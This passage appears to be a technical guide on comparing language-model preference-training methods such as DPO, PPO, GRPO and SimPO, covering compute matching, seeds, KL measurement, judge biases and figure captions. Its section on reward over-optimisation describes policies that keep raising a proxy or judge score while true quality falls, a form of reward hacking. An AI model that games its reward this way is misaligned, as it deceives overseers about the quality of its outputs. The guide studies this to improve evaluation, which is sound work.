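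3. Match the compute, including the cost of generating text. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li's GRPO run took 84 minutes on two GPUs and the DPO run took 20 minutes on one. By the clock, GRPO cost four times as much. In GPU-hours it cost more than eight times as much. Even that is generous to DPO, since its preference pairs came from the model's own answers and Li's compute budget has no entry for generating them.

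4. Save checkpoints at matched compute, for example after 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPU-hours. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that preference runs with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data. A comparison of final checkpoints would penalise such a run for going on too long. Steps are a poor substitute for compute. *CroCo* (2026) plots offline and online DPO against training steps, and offline DPO comes out ahead. Online steps cost more, so the plot probably understates that lead.

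5. Sample from every checkpoint in the same way, with the same prompts, template, temperature and length limit, and read the answers with the same program. Li's untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% on GSM8K with a lenient answer parser and 10.7% with one that demanded a set format. Under the strict parser, a method that taught the model nothing but the format would look like a triumph.

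6. Score the responses with a judge or reward model that no method trained on. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against small judge models. All the policies eventually earned very high scores from their own judge, but their scores from a separate, larger judge fell as training went on. The judge should also be unrelated to any model that wrote the training data, because such a link can inflate scores, a problem that *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes. A second judge is a useful check. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) re-scored its policies with another model, and the same method had the highest average.

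7. Measure KL from one reference model with one estimator. The reference should be the shared starting model, even for SimPO and ORPO, which don't use one in training. Different estimators can disagree widely on the same sample. The unit matters as well, because 0.02 nats per token is 4 nats over a 200-token response.

8. Repeat each run over several seeds and report intervals, after checking that the seeds do anything. Li's code never passed the seed to the part of PyTorch that shuffles the data, and three DPO runs all scored exactly 51.18%. After the fix, they scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, which gives a mean of 49.1% and a 95% interval of about ±1.9 points. That interval covers only the seeds. The choice of 1,319 test questions adds a standard error of about 1.4 points, although some of it cancels when all the methods answer the same questions.

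### Reward gained against KL

A common plot shows each checkpoint as one point. The horizontal axis shows the checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting model, and the vertical axis shows how much higher its responses score, on average, than the starting model's. Reward scores have no natural zero, so the plot uses the starting model's average as zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this for every reward model they used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. One method beats another on this plot if its points lie higher at the same KL.

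In the earlier toy case with two possible answers, suppose "blue" has a reward of 1 and "grey" has a reward of 0. Raising the probability of "blue" from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the average reward by 0.30, at a KL of 0.19.

There is a limit to how high a point can lie. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the best policy for a given KL coefficient has a gain of exactly

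gain = KL coefficient × [KL(policy‖start) + KL(start‖policy)].

The toy policy is the best one for a coefficient of 0.72, and 0.72 × (0.19 + 0.22) is about 0.30. For a real model, a program can estimate the limit before training by sampling responses from the starting model and weighting each by e^(reward/coefficient). About 1,000 samples per prompt are usually enough.

They compared four methods under this limit on two tasks: giving safe answers to harmful prompts (with Zephyr-7B) and summarising Reddit posts (with Pythia-1B). The methods were PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. PPO and GRPO each had 13 settings on the safety task and 15 on summarisation, and DPO had 18 on each task. The table shows the highest reward gain of each run, as a range from the worst setting to the best.

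| | Safety | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.886–2.117 | 0.175–0.282 |
| PPO | 0.918–2.084 | 0.011–0.214 |
| DPO | 0.512–1.690 | 0.044–0.218 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |

Best-of-N nearly reached the limit, but at the high-KL end it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt. Among the trained methods, settings mattered more on the safety task than the choice between PPO and GRPO. The best PPO run was 0.03 behind the best GRPO run, while the worst PPO run was more than a point behind it. A team that tried PPO once, with a poor setting, could have reported that GRPO gained twice as much.

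DPO's lower scores are harder to interpret. PPO and GRPO trained on the same reward model that scored the responses, while DPO trained only on preference pairs. The plot therefore shows how efficiently each method raises that reward, but not which method's responses people would prefer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also didn't test for reward hacking.

They also repeated PPO and GRPO, but not DPO, with five seeds and measured the area under each curve. PPO had the larger area on every seed, averaging 5.0 against 4.1 on safety and 2.2 against 1.7 on summarisation. A method can have a lower peak and a larger area if its reward rises sooner. This doesn't fully explain the summarisation result, because an area of 2.2 over the sweep's KL range of 7.96 implies an average gain of more than 0.27, higher than the peak of any PPO run in the table. Either the labels are wrong or the areas were calculated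 with a different KL range or reward scale, so they don't show which method is better.

KL, on the horizontal axis, also needs careful interpretation. Gao and colleagues found that PPO reached the same reward as best-of-N at a much higher KL, and they advise against using KL to compare how much optimisation two algorithms have applied. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot. KL is better treated as a drawback to weigh against the reward. The same KL can also have different consequences in different models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a method without a KL penalty over-optimised severely with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, at KL values that caused no immediate collapse with a smaller and a larger model.

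### Eight preference losses after equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each of eight losses over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT had 87.2%. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points, so the top seven are indistinguishable.

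One difference survived in larger models. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the two responses. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise losses, which push each response up or down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a benchmark judged by a model, the pairwise losses scored 19.0–21.5% and the pointwise ones 13.5–17.3%. Arbitrary labels would have a 1-in-70 chance of producing a separation this clean, because there are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. Mistral 7B showed the same separation. "Blur" describes the differences within each group better than the difference between the groups.

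### Eight algorithms at four model sizes

Li compared supervised fine-tuning, four preference losses and three versions of GRPO on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on GSM8K problems. Only the supervised and preference methods were run at the largest size. Li's main conclusion is that model scale matters most, with an effect of about 50 percentage points, followed by the general type of training (about 10), online versus offline training (about 9) and the loss function (about 1).

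The order of the methods changed with size:

| GSM8K accuracy | 1.5B | 7B, strict format | 7B, lenient parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SFT fell from first on the small model to last on the large one, and SimPO rose from last to first, so a ranking from a small model may not hold for a large one. SimPO came fourth under the lenient parser, so part of its rise came from formatting. The ranking also depended on the test. On MATH, which has harder problems, SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and one version of GRPO finished within 0.54 points of each other at 1.5B, a spread smaller than the standard error of a single score.

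The 50-point difference in scores between the smallest and largest models mostly reflects the starting models. After DPO, the smallest scored 34.0% and the largest 83.9%, but they had scored 19.6% and 75.8% before any of this training. The smallest was also tested without the eight worked examples that the largest received.

The 1-point figure for the loss function is weaker still. It seems to come from the gap between DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5B, which was 1.2 points before Li fixed the seeds and 3.2 points afterwards. Li also trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each, and their average scores ran from 38.2% to 53.9%. After a correction for 19 comparisons, none was significantly better than plain DPO, at 49.8%. But scores varied by about 2 points between seeds, so a variant would have needed a lead of roughly 7 points for an 80% chance of reaching significance. ORPO's 4-point lead may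 well be real even though it wasn't significant.

The variants also ran on default settings. SimPO, the worst of them, had a β of 0.1, a hundredth of the value that worked better in some of the original SimPO experiments. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO, it was among the best. Li's results support choosing the model before the loss function, but they don't show that the choice of loss function changes the score by only 1 point.

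### When a higher reward means worse responses

Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a policy trains too hard against an imperfect reward model. Human labels are expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled the data for smaller reward models, and PPO or best-of-N then optimised against those. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under PPO followed

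gold reward = d · (u − v · log d),

where u and v depend on the reward model. To take illustrative values, if u = 1 and v = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when KL is 7.4. It drops to 0.98 at a KL of 25, and beyond about 55 the policy is worse than the starting model. In these experiments a KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't raise the gold reward available at a given KL.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump for DPO, IPO and a related loss, SLiC. They tested seven values of β and three model sizes, and the same formula fitted well with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. IPO and larger models were less prone to over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation also affects methods that select among samples at inference time.

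The amount of preference data affects where the peak comes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget. A budget much larger than log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, as they did, raises that ceiling by only about 40% if we ignore constants. Their measurements fit the formula closely, though log M without the square root fits almost as well in several cases. They also used a gold model instead of people and selected or reweighted samples instead of training policies.

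In a comparison of PPO and DPO, PPO's reward model should be trained on the same preference pairs as DPO. Otherwise PPO may peak early just because its reward model had less data. Plotting the training reward and an independent score against the same KL axis helps to locate the peak. If the training reward keeps rising after the independent score starts to fall, the later checkpoints are over-optimised.

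### What judges favour

An independent judge also has biases, some of them about properties that alignment training changes, such as response length. DPO often makes responses longer.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judge models compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The longer summary's win rate fell to 57% when every summary had to fit the same length budget. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when human annotators called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, in medical evaluations, doubling a response's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 to 3 places in the rankings.

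The size of the bias depends on the judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, padded answers to nearly three times their length and subtracted the share of verdicts for the short version from the share for the long one. The difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Formatting had a larger effect. Given the same content with and without markdown, four of the five judges chose markdown 73–97% of the time on a sample of pairs, compared with 57% for two human annotators. A policy could therefore gain many wins by learning to use headings and bullet points.

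Studies differ on how much presentation order affects verdicts. Zarei and colleagues found that swapping two summaries reversed up to 53% of verdicts, whereas Soumik found almost no position bias. Much of this difference probably arose because Soumik's judges could declare a tie and Zarei's at first could not. Allowing ties and asking for a judgment on each criterion cut the disagreement between orders in Zarei's study by 44–65%.

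It therefore makes sense to show each pair in both orders, allow ties, and report average response length beside the raw and length-controlled win rates. Length control can overcorrect when a longer answer is better because it is complete. People should check a sample of the verdicts, particularly where the two win rates differ.

### Drawing and reviewing a figure

Each loss should have its own panel and vertical axis. Outcomes such as win rate or reward gain should be plotted against GPU-hours or KL in a separate panel, where all the methods share one vertical axis.

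Li's 20 variants show why the losses need separate panels. SPPO ended with a loss of 84 and Cal-DPO with losses between 10 and 45. Li describes both as pathological, yet the two methods scored 52.6% and 52.2%, above DPO's 49.8%. Cal-DPO's loss may also have been normal. In the form Gorbatovski and colleagues give, it contains two squared distances from a target, so it starts at 50.7 when β = 0.1. Ending between 10 and 45 would then be an ordinary decrease.

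Captions for loss panels should include the unit, the averaging rule, β, any smoothing and the library version. Captions for outcome panels should include the judge's name, the number of prompts and seeds, what the error bars cover, and whether any method used the scoring model in training. A reviewer can check the first value of each loss against its formula and confirm that every method had the same number of tuning trials.

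One of Li's own captions needs correcting. It accompanies the loss curves of the 0.5-billion-parameter models and states that "DPO converges to lower loss", while SimPO's loss stays higher and noisier and is flat on validation data. DPO's loss starts at 0.693. With Li's settings, SimPO's starts at about 0.97 if the policy gives both responses the same average log-probability. To bring it down to 0.693, the policy would have to favour the chosen response by 5 nats per token. A lead of half a nat per token, which is already large, only lowers it to 0.94. SimPO's curve would be high and nearly flat whether or not the model was improving. A better caption would be:

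> The plots show training loss (left) and validation loss (right) for DPO and SimPO on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, in nats, averaged over pairs. Each method has its own vertical axis. The two losses are different functions, so their heights do not rank the methods. DPO uses β = 0.1, and its loss starts at 0.693. SimPO uses β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, and its loss starts at about 0.97. The curves are smoothed over [number of steps]. Training used [library name and version]. GSM8K accuracy is 34.0% for DPO and 26.1% for SimPO.

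Here the method with the lower loss also had the higher accuracy, which makes the original caption easy to believe. With the 7-billion-parameter models and the same β and γ, SimPO scored 2 points higher than DPO under the strict parser.
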